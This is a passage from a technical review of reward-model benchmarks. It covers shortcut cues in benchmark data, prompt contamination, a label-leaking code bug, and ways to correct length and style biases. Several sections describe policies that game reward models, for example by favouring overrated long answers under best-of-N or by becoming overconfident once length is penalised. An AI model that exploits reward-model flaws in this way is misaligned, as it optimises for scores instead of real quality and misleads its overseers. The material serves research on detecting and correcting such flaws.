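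DeepSeek-V3.2 is also one of the tested judges. When it had to rank the four answers without knowing the intended one, it put that answer first only 46.8% of the time. Ranking four long answers at once is hard, so this doesn't show that half the labels are wrong. But agreeing that a prompt suits a given answer is much easier than picking that answer out of four, and only the second task tests whether the label is the one users would choose. People who hadn't seen the labels could pick from the four answers in a few hundred sets, which would give RMGAP a human accuracy to compare with the best models' 49%.

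## Checking benchmark data for cues that give the answer away

Benchmark builders can use three checks to find shortcuts in the pairs before any reward model scores them. These checks matter because some cues identify the right answer almost perfectly. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, for example, a box around the result identified every right answer.

### Scoring the pairs with a one-line rule

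The easiest check is to score a trivial rule as if it were a reward model. The benchmark's builder picks a rule, such as "prefer the longer answer" or "prefer the answer with more list items", applies it to every pair, counts each tie as half a point, and compares the accuracy with 50%. Accuracy well below 50% is as much of a warning as accuracy well above it, because the reversed rule would then score well.

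Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer was chosen in 56 to 63% of the pairs in their three datasets. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, got a different result on Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from people in five countries. On 66,540 held-out pairs, the answer with more words was chosen 50.8% of the time, and the answer with more characters 49.6%. The word-count result is statistically significant, but a reward model would gain almost no accuracy from favoring the longer answer by either measure.

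Evaluators should also run the rule on each subset separately, because opposite cues can cancel out in the overall score. If the longer answer is right in 80% of a benchmark's chat pairs and 20% of its code pairs, the rule scores 50% on an equal mix of the two. A reward model that had learned to prefer the longer answer in chat and the shorter one in code would still score 80%.

### Hiding the prompt

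One-line rules only test for cues that somebody has thought of. A classifier trained on the answers without their prompts can find others. The builder divides the labeled answers into perhaps five groups, trains a simple text classifier on four of them to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, and tests it on the fifth. After repeating this until each group has been the test group once, the builder counts how often the classifier rated the chosen answer in a pair above the rejected one. Chance is again 50%.

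All answers to one prompt have to stay together when the data is split into training and test sets. When an answer appears in several pairs, a random split can put it in both sets, and the classifier can then memorize that this answer usually wins. Eldagla and colleagues split their own synthetic data by whole prompts for this reason.

In the inference data that Gururangan and colleagues checked this way, a good score was a clear sign of a flaw. A good score is harder to interpret with preference pairs, because a capable classifier might notice false statements or arithmetic mistakes without seeing the prompt, and these do make an answer worse. A classifier that only counts words is less likely to notice such errors, so its success is better evidence of a shortcut.

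RMGAP passes this check by design, because no ranking that ignores the prompt can beat chance on it. On small benchmarks, a score near 50% is only weak evidence that the data has no cues. For example, RewardBench 2's Math subset has 183 prompts, which may be too few for a classifier to learn a cue that exists.

### Searching for features one at a time

A classifier can show that a cue exists without showing what it is. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for cues that a person can read and check. Their method has four steps:

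- GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text.
- Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and the program merges near-duplicates.
- The program runs each line of code on all the examples and tests whether the pattern is associated with a label. It does this on 70% of the data, with a correction for the number of patterns tested.
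- It tests the surviving patterns again on the other 30% and keeps those that are still significant.

An odds ratio measures the strength of an association. The invented table below covers 100 prompts, each with one right answer and three wrong ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a list | 20 | 150 |
| No list | 80 | 150 |

Among answers with a list, the odds of being wrong are 150 to 20, or 7.5. Among answers without one, they are 150 to 80, or about 1.9. The odds ratio is the odds with a list divided by the odds without one, which is 4. An odds ratio of 1 would mean lists are not associated with the label.

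Ravuru and Srivastava also report precision, the share of answers with the feature that have the associated label. Here it is 150 out of 170, or 88%, which is less impressive than it looks because 75% of all answers are wrong.

A cue can have a high odds ratio but be too rare to raise a score by much. A phrase that appeared in four of the 100 right answers and one of the 300 wrong ones would have an odds ratio of about 12, three times that of lists, but it would appear in only five of the 400 answers.

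### Cues in RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava searched each subset of RewardBench 2 separately. The table shows some of what they found.

| Subset | Significant features | Example | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | wrong | 6.39 | 82% |
| Focus | | More than three bullet points | wrong | 6.11 | 81% |
| Safety | 61 | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | right | 161 | 100% |
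| Safety | | Apologetic word such as "sorry" | right | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | right | 22.7 | 86% |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headers | right | 2.83 | 47% |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | wrong | 2.0 | 84% |
| Precise Instruction Following | 0 | | | | |

Some features overlap, so there are fewer separate cues than features. For example, the list for Focus includes both "more than 300 words" and "more than 350 words".

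In Focus, wrong answers tend to be longer and more heavily formatted than right ones. The odds ratio and precision for length imply that about 40% of right answers have 300 words or fewer, compared with about 10% of wrong ones. A rule that picked one of these short answers at random, and guessed when there were none, would be right roughly 45% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Ravuru and Srivastava say that their search recovers known biases of reward models, but the cue in Focus runs opposite to the best-known bias, a preference for long, formatted answers. A reward model with that preference would lose accuracy on Focus, while one that had learned to distrust such answers would gain. This may partly explain why the best model that Malik and colleagues trained on Skywork data did so much better on Focus than the best one trained on Tulu data. The Skywork data includes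 about 8,500 pairs designed to counter biases such as a preference for length. But a rule that scores 45% can't explain most of the Skywork-trained model's score, which was above 90%.

The same cue is weaker in Ties, where answers much longer than the prompt are also more likely to be wrong. In that subset, the presence of a Harry Potter house name predicts a right answer with an odds ratio of 3.6. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to annotation noise. It seems more likely that one of the questions asks for a house, so the names are the right answers.

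The Math phrase sounds like one language model's usual opening. Eight models wrote the answers in that subset, so the phrase may indicate which model wrote an answer more than how good the answer is. The phrase is also rare: the published figures are consistent with it appearing in 14 answers in the final test, 12 of them correct.

None of the 95 candidate patterns the program tested in Precise Instruction Following survived. One likely reason is that the same model wrote all four answers to each prompt, so the writer's style couldn't give away the right one. Another is the small sample. With 160 prompts, the final test has only about 48 right answers and 144 wrong ones. A feature present in 20% of the wrong answers would need to appear in about a third of the right ones to be significant. Ravuru and Srivastava add that their patterns may be unable to express whatever cues the subset has.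 A line of code can count words or headings, but it can't easily recognise tone or topic.

Their method of confirming features also has a weakness. They keep the proportions of right and wrong answers the same in both parts of the data, but don't say whether they keep all answers to the same prompt in the same part. If a feature is common because of one unusual prompt, that prompt's answers could fall in both parts, making the second test less independent than it appears.

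### Cues that are part of the right answer

The very high odds ratio of 161 in Safety depends on a single empty cell. A precision of 100% means that no wrong answer in the final test had the feature, so the usual formula divides by zero. Adding 0.5 to every cell, a common fix, gives 161 if 22 of about 135 right answers had the feature and none of about 405 wrong ones did. One wrong answer with the feature would have lowered the odds ratio to about 79. The figure of 25.5 for apologetic words is even less certain, because it seems to come from eight right answers and one wrong one.

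The feature with the odds ratio of 161 requires both a prompt about personal information and an answer with a refusal phrase, although *UNMASK* describes it in its main text as simply an apology. The right answer in this subset always declines at least part of the request. A refusal phrase is therefore usually a sign that the answer does what it should, and a reward model that scores it highly on these prompts is behaving as intended.

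An answer can decline a request without apologizing. To test whether a reward model relies on apologies, researchers could remove them from refusals, or add them to answers that comply, and see how the scores change.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran this kind of test on natural language inference classifiers, not reward models. They found ten features that predicted the label in MNLI, a large inference dataset, and used GPT-4o to rewrite examples to remove each feature without changing the correct label. If a classifier relied on the feature, its probability for the associated label should have fallen. This happened for nine features with the language model BERT, but only six with RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining. Both had learned from the same data, so the presence of a cue did not determine whether a model used it.

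The feature with the highest odds ratio, 10, had no clear effect on either classifier. It required a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis. That test had only 27 distinct examples, so it could have missed a modest effect. The paper has no comparable results for RewardBench 2, so the features listed for that benchmark are only possible shortcuts.

### A flaw that separated every pair

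The cues in RewardBench 2 come from the answers, but software can also introduce cues later, when it prepares the text for the model. Eldagla and colleagues found an extreme case of this.

Eldagla and colleagues were comparing their method with LoRe (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which fits reward models to individual users. LoRe learns a small number of scoring rules that all users share and gives each user a different mix of them. Eldagla and colleagues used the code Bose and colleagues released.

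That code stored each chosen answer as a string, meaning plain text, but each rejected answer as a list with the text inside it. The next step inserted both into the format that the language model expects. Python prints a list with its brackets and quotation marks, so the model received pairs like this invented one:

- Chosen: Paris is the capital of France.
- Rejected: ['Lyon is the capital of France.']

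A rule that checked only for the bracket could order every pair correctly. With this flaw, held-out accuracy was about 0.98. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers as plain strings, it fell to about 0.59, no better than the reward model the method started from. They also discarded the 151 conversation turns, out of 12,999, that had no rejected answer. The original code had represented the missing answer as an empty pair of brackets.

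The held-out data didn't reveal the flaw because the same code had prepared both the training and test pairs. The brackets predicted the label equally well in both, as the position of the stars and moons did in the toy example of Geirhos and colleagues. Holding out different users or prompts wouldn't have helped, since every rejected answer had the brackets.

The flaw also distorted the comparison with the starting reward model. That model had not been trained to associate brackets with bad answers, but the personalised version had, so the improvement looked like a benefit of personalisation. Eldagla and colleagues write that the LoRe researchers confirmed in private correspondence that the flaw had affected their published accuracies.

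A second mistake affected the starting model, where the code used a column of numbers from an internal layer instead of loading the model's scoring layer. Eldagla and colleagues corrected this too, so their baseline is the actual reward model.

Annotators disagree about preferences often enough that an accuracy of 0.98 should look suspicious. Another warning sign was that the scoring rules LoRe learned had all converged on one that detected the brackets, although the method is meant to find several.

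A classifier given the answers without the prompt would have found the flaw at once, but only if it was run on the text in its final form. The published preference data contained no such brackets, so checking that data would not have revealed the flaw. The longer-answer rule would probably have missed it too, because the brackets and quotation marks add only a few characters.

### Benchmark prompts in the training data

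A benchmark can also give away its answers if a reward model has trained on them. Nathan Lambert, posting as natolambert, found the overlap between RewardBench and the first Skywork dataset by using a script to search their prompts for shared runs of 7 to 13 words.

Mathematics and code made up 530 of the 673 matching RewardBench prompts. The code matches were spread almost evenly over six programming languages, with 44 to 53 in each, probably because the benchmark uses the same problems in every language. Only 36 matches came from the LLMBar pairs, where reward models differed most.

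Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, ran the script on their own data and on two other public datasets that many developers use.

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

Skywork was therefore not the worst case. More than a quarter of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts had a match in Preference 700K.

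To clean their data, Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra, the machine-written dataset where most of the overlap came from. This eliminated 92% of the matching training prompts, but 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match elsewhere in the data. They then retrained both of their reward models. Each cell shows the RewardBench score before and after cleaning.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
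|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 92.5% → 93.1% | 95.8% → 94.7% | 87.3% → 88.4% | 90.6% → 92.7% | 96.2% → 96.7% |
| Skywork, 27B | 93.8% → 94.3% | 95.8% → 96.1% | 91.4% → 89.9% | 92.0% → 93.0% | 96.1% → 98.1% |

After cleaning, the overall scores rose by about half a point, and scores on Reasoning, the category with most of the matches, rose for both models. If the overlap had inflated the scores, cleaning should have lowered them. Liu and colleagues also removed all the remaining matches and got nearly identical results. They suspect that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with RewardBench's labels, but they didn't examine this closely.

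The changes are small enough to be noise, especially since Liu and colleagues retrained only one model of each size. They also used a small validation set to decide when to stop training the new models, which they don't mention doing for the original ones. Still, the results make it unlikely that the shared prompts added several points, so those prompts can't easily explain why outside models fell so far short of their predicted scores on RewardBench 2.

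The lack of an effect is plausible because the script matched only prompts. The Magpie pairs had their own answers, which another reward model, ArmoRM, had labelled.

Some matches may not involve the same question. Two prompts that both begin "Write a Python function that takes a list" share more than seven consecutive words, but may ask for different functions. The search can also miss real overlap. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang points out that it won't find a paraphrased question and may miss a multiple-choice question with its options in a different order.

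*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) takes its test pairs from the original validation sets of two public preference datasets. Developers usually leave these sets out of training, so a reward model is less likely to have seen the pairs. The validation and training sets come from the same collection process, though, so they can still share shortcuts.

Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on any of its text. Liu and colleagues compared eight versions of the training loss by their RewardBench scores. The best three were within 0.2 points of each other, so the choice between them could easily reflect chance features of that test set. With further data selection, they later scored up to 96.8%, but they didn't release those models, partly because they couldn't tell whether the gains were real or due to overfitting.

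The RewardBench maintainers responded to the overlap by adding a leaderboard warning for models known to have used the Skywork data. Wang argues that this gives developers a reason to keep their training data secret. He would prefer that leaderboards state whether each model's data is public and that some benchmarks keep their test pairs private.

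## Attempts to remove shortcuts, tested on held-out data

Developers who find a shortcut can try to remove it by changing the training data, the training objective or the finished reward model. They usually judge success by higher accuracy on opposed pairs, where the shortcut favours the wrong answer. But accuracy on those pairs also rises if the reward model acquires the opposite bias.

### A correction that reversed the bias

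In a control experiment in *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on the 2024 Skywork preference pairs, then trained it again with weights that depended only on length. A pair counted for less if the chosen answer was longer and for more if the rejected answer was longer.

| Test | Ordinary training | Weighted by length | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
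| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 46.3% | −41.3 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.0% | 66.7% | −3.3 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.0% | 72.0% | +30.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 74.0% | 64.6% | −9.4 |

The new Hard score is slightly above the 71.1% of NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model trained on English data, but NVIDIA's model scores 19 points higher on Normal pairs. The 30-point gain comes with a preference for shorter answers, which makes accuracy higher on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. Better judgment can't explain the gain, because accuracy fell on Normal pairs, where both answers have the same style. A model that always preferred the plainer answer would score 100% on Hard pairs and 0% on Easy ones, regardless of content. Hard accuracy alone is therefore a poor target, because the quickest way to raise it is to reverse the bias.

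The control was harsh because, under the published formula, a pair's weight turns negative once the chosen answer's lead in words is about 0.4 standard deviations above average. In their main method, Wang and colleagues handle negative weights by swapping the labels. If they did the same here, the control trained the model to prefer many of the worse answers. They ran it only once and accept that a gentler version might do better, so the result doesn't prove that every length-based correction will fail.

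### Weighting each pair by its effect

The main method in the paper, called patterning, measures how each training pair affects the benchmark scores. It has four steps:

- Train a reward model on all the pairs as usual.
- Sample 400 slightly different versions of its parameters, all close to the original.
- For each version, record the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. If the Hard loss tends to be low in the same versions as a training pair's loss, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.
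- Calculate the smallest change in the weights that should shift the three losses in the desired direction, then train a new model with those weights.

The third step uses a covariance. For a training pair z and a group of benchmark pairs g,

χ(g, z) = −Cov(loss on g, loss on z − average training loss)

A negative value means more weight on z should lower the loss on g. The weight of z is 1 + α(χ⁺t)_z, where t lists the desired changes in the Easy, Normal and Hard losses, χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of covariances, and α sets the strength of the reweighting. Wang and colleagues used t = (2, −1, −2), so they intended the loss on Easy pairs to rise. About 5% of the training pairs received negative weights, so their labels were swapped.

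A second version has fifteen targets instead of three. It treats each domain separately and divides safety into prompts that should be refused and prompts that should be answered. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
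| Patterning, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

(Ordinary training scores 3.4 points higher on RewardBench 2 here than in the control experiment, so only changes within each experiment are comparable.)

Most of the gain on Hard pairs comes from a weaker preference for style. In the two-number model, the style effect falls from 0.67 to 0.23 with three targets and to 0.43 with fifteen. The content signal starts at 0.48 and ends at 0.40 with three targets and 0.49 with fifteen, so it improves little, if at all. Reducing the style effect to 0.23 alone should have raised the average of the Easy and Hard scores from 65% to about 68%. The average stayed at 65%, so the three-target version must have lost some accuracy for other reasons.

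In chat, Easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5% and Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, so the overall preference for elaborate answers disappeared. Both scores are still below the 74.3% on Normal chat pairs, which suggests that style still affects individual pairs in both directions. In code, the Easy, Normal and Hard scores each changed by less than one point.

The bias reversed on safety prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, while Hard accuracy rose from 74.9% to 89.1%. The right answer to these prompts is a full reply, and the wrong one is a refusal, which is often short. Wang and colleagues found 2,112 similar training pairs, in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The method gave these pairs an average weight of only 0.27 and reversed the labels of more than a quarter of them.

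Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the fall in Easy accuracy on these prompts from 44 points to 13. The overall gain on Hard pairs stayed at about 14 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 stayed at 1.4 points. The version with fifteen targets avoided most of the fall in Easy accuracy without this reset, but lost three times as much on RewardBench 2.

None of these scores comes from a fully held-out test. Wang and colleagues took the targets from RM-Bench and then measured the result on the same 1,327 prompts. They acknowledge that they also looked at RewardBench 2 scores when choosing the targets and the strength of the correction.

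The three-target weights from Gemma 2 9B also helped other models without being recalculated. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and by 13.6 points on the 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B. The weights therefore capture something the Gemma models share, but much of the benefit disappears with a different base model and training setup. Reusing the weights avoids a calculation that took about 2,000 hours on NVIDIA's B200 processors.

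### Adding rewritten answers

Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, creates new pairs, whereas patterning can only reweight the pairs a developer already has. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) lists qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The better version becomes the chosen answer, and the reward model learns to respond to that quality.

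Crome also adds pairs labelled as ties. It takes two answers to one question and places them under an unrelated question. Neither answer is now useful, so length, layout and other differences between them shouldn't matter. Developers don't have to know in advance which shortcuts the reward model uses. For a tied pair with a score difference of d, the loss is

Tie loss = −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

This term is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.55 when they differ by three points. The published training formula subtracts the term instead of adding it, which would encourage large differences, but the surrounding text makes clear that this is a sign error. Srivastava and colleagues mainly kept new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked wrongly or with low confidence.

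The Crome paper tests Crome against ordinary training and against RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons unrelated to the question. The table gives RewardBench results for Bradley-Terry models trained from Gemma 2 9B.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
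| Crome | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

Crome's lead over RRM comes mostly from Safety. On Chat Hard, where the wrong answer often reads better, a model that scores each answer separately does seven points better with Crome than with ordinary training, but three points worse than with RRM. When the model is given both answers together, Crome beats RRM by about one point.

The Safety gain may come partly from information about harmful answers that the reward model learns from Gemini's rewrites. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker language model, Gemma 3 27B, and Crome still beat RRM on average. This makes it less likely that information from Gemini explains the whole gain, although Gemma is still three times as large as the reward model.

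reWordBench provides a better held-out test, because Crome's training pairs did not deliberately include its changes. The benchmark wasn't public, so Srivastava and colleagues recreated 23 of the changes with advice from its developers. The next table uses models that read both answers together, with Gemma 3 27B as the rewriter.

| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
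| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 |

Crome scored 7.9 points higher than ordinary training on reWordBench. It was already 4.5 points ahead on the original pairs, and its score fell by 3.4 points less when the pairs were changed. Nearly all of its lead over RRM was present before the changes. The rewritten answers seem to have improved ranking in general but added little robustness beyond what RRM provides.

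Srivastava and colleagues also tried a different kind of tie, in which they rewrote the rejected answer so that its content matched the chosen answer's but kept other features of its style. This version did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, so a developer who chose between them by ordinary accuracy would pick the less robust one.

As Wang and colleagues point out, the Crome experiments don't include RM-Bench. Without separate results for aligned, neutral and opposed pairs, we can't tell whether Crome weakened the preference for length and formatting, reversed it, or improved judgment enough to outweigh it.

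### Collecting better data

The Skywork-Reward-V2 team changed the data on a much larger scale, training its standard models on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Wang and colleagues reproduce the team's RM-Bench scores, which can be compared with the score of their own Llama 3.1 8B model, trained on the older data.

| Base model and training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
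|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 Skywork data | 86.2% | 71.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Skywork-Reward-V2 data | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork-Reward-V2 data | 91.5% | 84.1% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, Skywork-Reward-V2 data | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

Accuracy rose on all three groups. A bias in the opposite direction would have lowered the Easy score, and a weaker style preference alone would not have raised the Normal score by more than 23 points. The new model therefore seems to be much better at telling right answers from wrong ones on this benchmark. Differences in how the two teams weighted the domains could account for a few points at most.

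The data doesn't help every base model equally, though. Qwen3 8B is about the same size as Llama 3.1 8B, but its Hard score is 16 points lower. The team hasn't released the data, so other researchers can't check it for overlap with RM-Bench. That check matters most for the variant trained on all 40 million pairs, which has the best Hard score but did badly in Zhilin Wang's test for overfitting.

### Editing a finished model

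Other methods change how a trained reward model computes its scores, without changing the training data. SteerRM (Sun et al., 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find the features that respond to Markdown. It then suppresses those features during scoring.

According to figures Wang and colleagues quote, SteerRM raised the Hard score of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B by 9.2 points, lowered its Easy score by 5.0 and lowered its Normal score by 0.8. It weakened the preference for style and slightly reduced accuracy on same-style pairs. The researchers had identified the features from separate pairs written for the purpose. When they used samples from RM-Bench instead, the gain on Hard pairs rose to 13.2 points. The extra four points may come from clearer examples of formatting in RM-Bench, but they may also come from fitting the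 correction to the test.

Some corrections reduce only the statistic their developers targeted. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-tested a length correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. The correction fits a smooth curve to the relationship between length and score across many answers, then subtracts that curve from the scores. On the AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037.

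That correlation pools answers to different prompts, but best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, after the correction, all four recent reward models in the test favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers, and the four recent ones did so more strongly than before.

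The effects on the selected answers were mixed. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two others. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one model. All of these cases would have been successes if judged by the pooled correlation.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a method from *One Bias After Another*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The method trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect a feature such as length or expressed uncertainty from the reward model's internal activity. It then removes the direction the probe relies on from that activity. The original tests used pairs designed to reveal the targeted biases. When Lamparth and colleagues used the corrected models for best-of-N selection, results improved for four of the five reward models but got worse in at least one setting. The method therefore transferred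 fairly well to a new use, but not reliably enough to assume it will work without testing.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias can lead the policy to exploit another instead of solving the problem, which they call reward bias substitution. RLHF reinforces any feature that raises the policy's reward. If developers stop rewarding length, the policy may rely more on another feature that the reward model scores highly, such as a confident tone.

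They tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and a penalty for length:

Reward = reward model score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They did four training runs at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. The table compares the runs without a penalty (λ = 0) to those with the highest penalty (λ = 8).

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
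| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original policy's level, so the penalty caused the damage, not RLHF in general.

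It is less clear how the penalty did this. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the effect to the reward model's preference for confident answers, which the policy exploited once long answers were penalised. But leaving out qualifications is also an easy way to shorten an answer, regardless of how the reward model scores them. A policy trained to be brief may drop useful reasoning for the same reason. Training with the length penalty alone would help to separate these explanations.

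The penalty was also very strong. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowered an answer's score by eight points, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that leads by eight points is preferred more than 99.9% of the time. A milder penalty might shorten answers with less harm. The experiment also used only one small policy and one reward model.

The training experiment found no significant change in how often the policy gave in to users, even though this bias seems linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the prompt, answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might be expected to increase flattery.

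### Why a fixed test set can miss the change

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always tell a successful correction from a harmful one. Their proof uses a simple imaginary reward model that adds up three features: length, a second surface feature and real quality. The correction removes length from the sum. If the features follow a normal distribution in the starting policy's answers, the policy's averages after training change as follows:

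- Change in real quality = −Cov(length, quality)/β
- Change in the second feature = −Cov(length, second feature)/β

Here β is the constant that limits how far training can move the policy. Removing the reward for length improves quality if the policy's longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better. A fixed test set of other answers doesn't measure these covariances, so a reward model can have the same test score in both cases.

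The result shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. It also depends on the test answers coming from a different source than the policy. If they come from the starting policy and β is known, researchers can reweight them to estimate the outcome, though the estimate is unreliable when the trained policy produces answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

The definition of substitution is also broad, covering any change in the average of an untargeted surface feature as long as real quality doesn't improve. In the proof's example, the second feature becomes less common after the correction. Most people wouldn't call that a new bias, so a useful report should give the direction and size of each change as well as labeling it substitution.

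### What a convincing test needs

A test of a correction should report separate accuracies for aligned, neutral and opposed pairs. If only opposed accuracy rises and aligned accuracy falls, the style preference has weakened or reversed. If opposed accuracy ends up above aligned accuracy, the correction has probably gone too far. A clear gain on neutral pairs is the best sign of better judgment, if the pairs are really neutral. Researchers should also report these figures for each domain, because an overall score can hide differences between domains. Patterning removed the bias in chat, left it in code and reversed it on harmless safety prompts.

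The test also has to include biases that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery in the policy's answers. They reviewed 30 published methods and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution of one bias for another. Twelve had reported improvements in results with a policy but lacked the necessary measurements of other features. Even a test that tracks many features can only rule out substitution among those features.

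A benchmark is no longer held out once researchers take examples from it for the correction or use its scores to choose settings. They then need another set of prompts and answers for the final test, preferably with types of changes that the correction never used. They also need several training runs. Across five runs of patterning with three targets, Hard accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so a gain of two or three points from a single run could easily be noise.

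Ordinary accuracy shows whether a correction makes the reward model worse at ranking responses. The length-only control lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2, which would have revealed the problem even without the Easy score. However, accuracy doesn't reflect changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but in RLHF it has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy moves less far from its starting point. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction.

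They also suggest applying only part of a correction when the full version makes results worse. If removing half of the length effect improves the policy's answers, the full correction was too strong. If every amount of correction makes the answers worse, length was probably a useful indicator of quality.

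## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the results of using a reward model

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers. In use, the policy generates the answers, and the reward model's scores determine which ones a system returns or reinforces. Answers that the reward model badly overrates may be rare in a test set, but selection and training both favor the highest-scoring answers, so the overrated ones tend to be returned or reinforced.

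### How a rare error can win

An invented example shows the effect in best-of-N sampling. Suppose half of a policy's answers to a question are right. Another 48% are wrong, and the reward model always scores them below the right ones. The last 2% are also wrong, but the reward model scores them above all the others because they are very long. The reward model's accuracy is then 96% on pairs of one right and one wrong answer from this policy.

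Best-of-N returns a right answer if the sample contains at least one right answer and no long answers. The probability of this is 0.98^N − 0.48^N.

| Answers sampled (N) | Chance that the selected answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 64 | 27% |

Selecting from four answers helps a great deal, but selecting from 64 does worse than a random draw because 73% of 64-answer samples contain at least one long wrong answer. If the same 4% error rate came from independent noise in every score, pairwise accuracy would be the same, but best-of-64 would return a right answer more than 99% of the time.

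RM-Bench's example about Schrödinger's cat works the same way on a small scale. Best-of-2 sampling would return the right answer if the other candidate were the wrong answer of similar length, but adding the longer wrong answer would make it return that one instead.

RLHF can go further, because training makes overrated answers more common. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the ideal result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

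π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

If the long wrong answers score one point above the right ones, the right ones score one point above the other wrong ones, and β is 0.25, the share of long wrong answers rises from 2% to 68%. Developers usually stop training well before this point, so the formula shows which way training pushes the share rather than the expected result.

Instead of using a benchmark, researchers can train a policy with the reward model and judge the policy's answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this is expensive and noisy, and that the result may depend on the training algorithm, the amount of computation and other choices. When people judge the trained policy, their approval is also both the training signal and the test, so the same mistakes can affect both. Researchers have therefore run a few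 such experiments to test whether benchmark scores predict the results.

### Four reward models and their policies

Liu and colleagues tested RM-Bench on four reward models from the Allen Institute's Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset. They also had a policy trained with each reward model using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. All four policies started from the same 13-billion-parameter model and used the same training settings, so differences between them should come mainly from the reward models.

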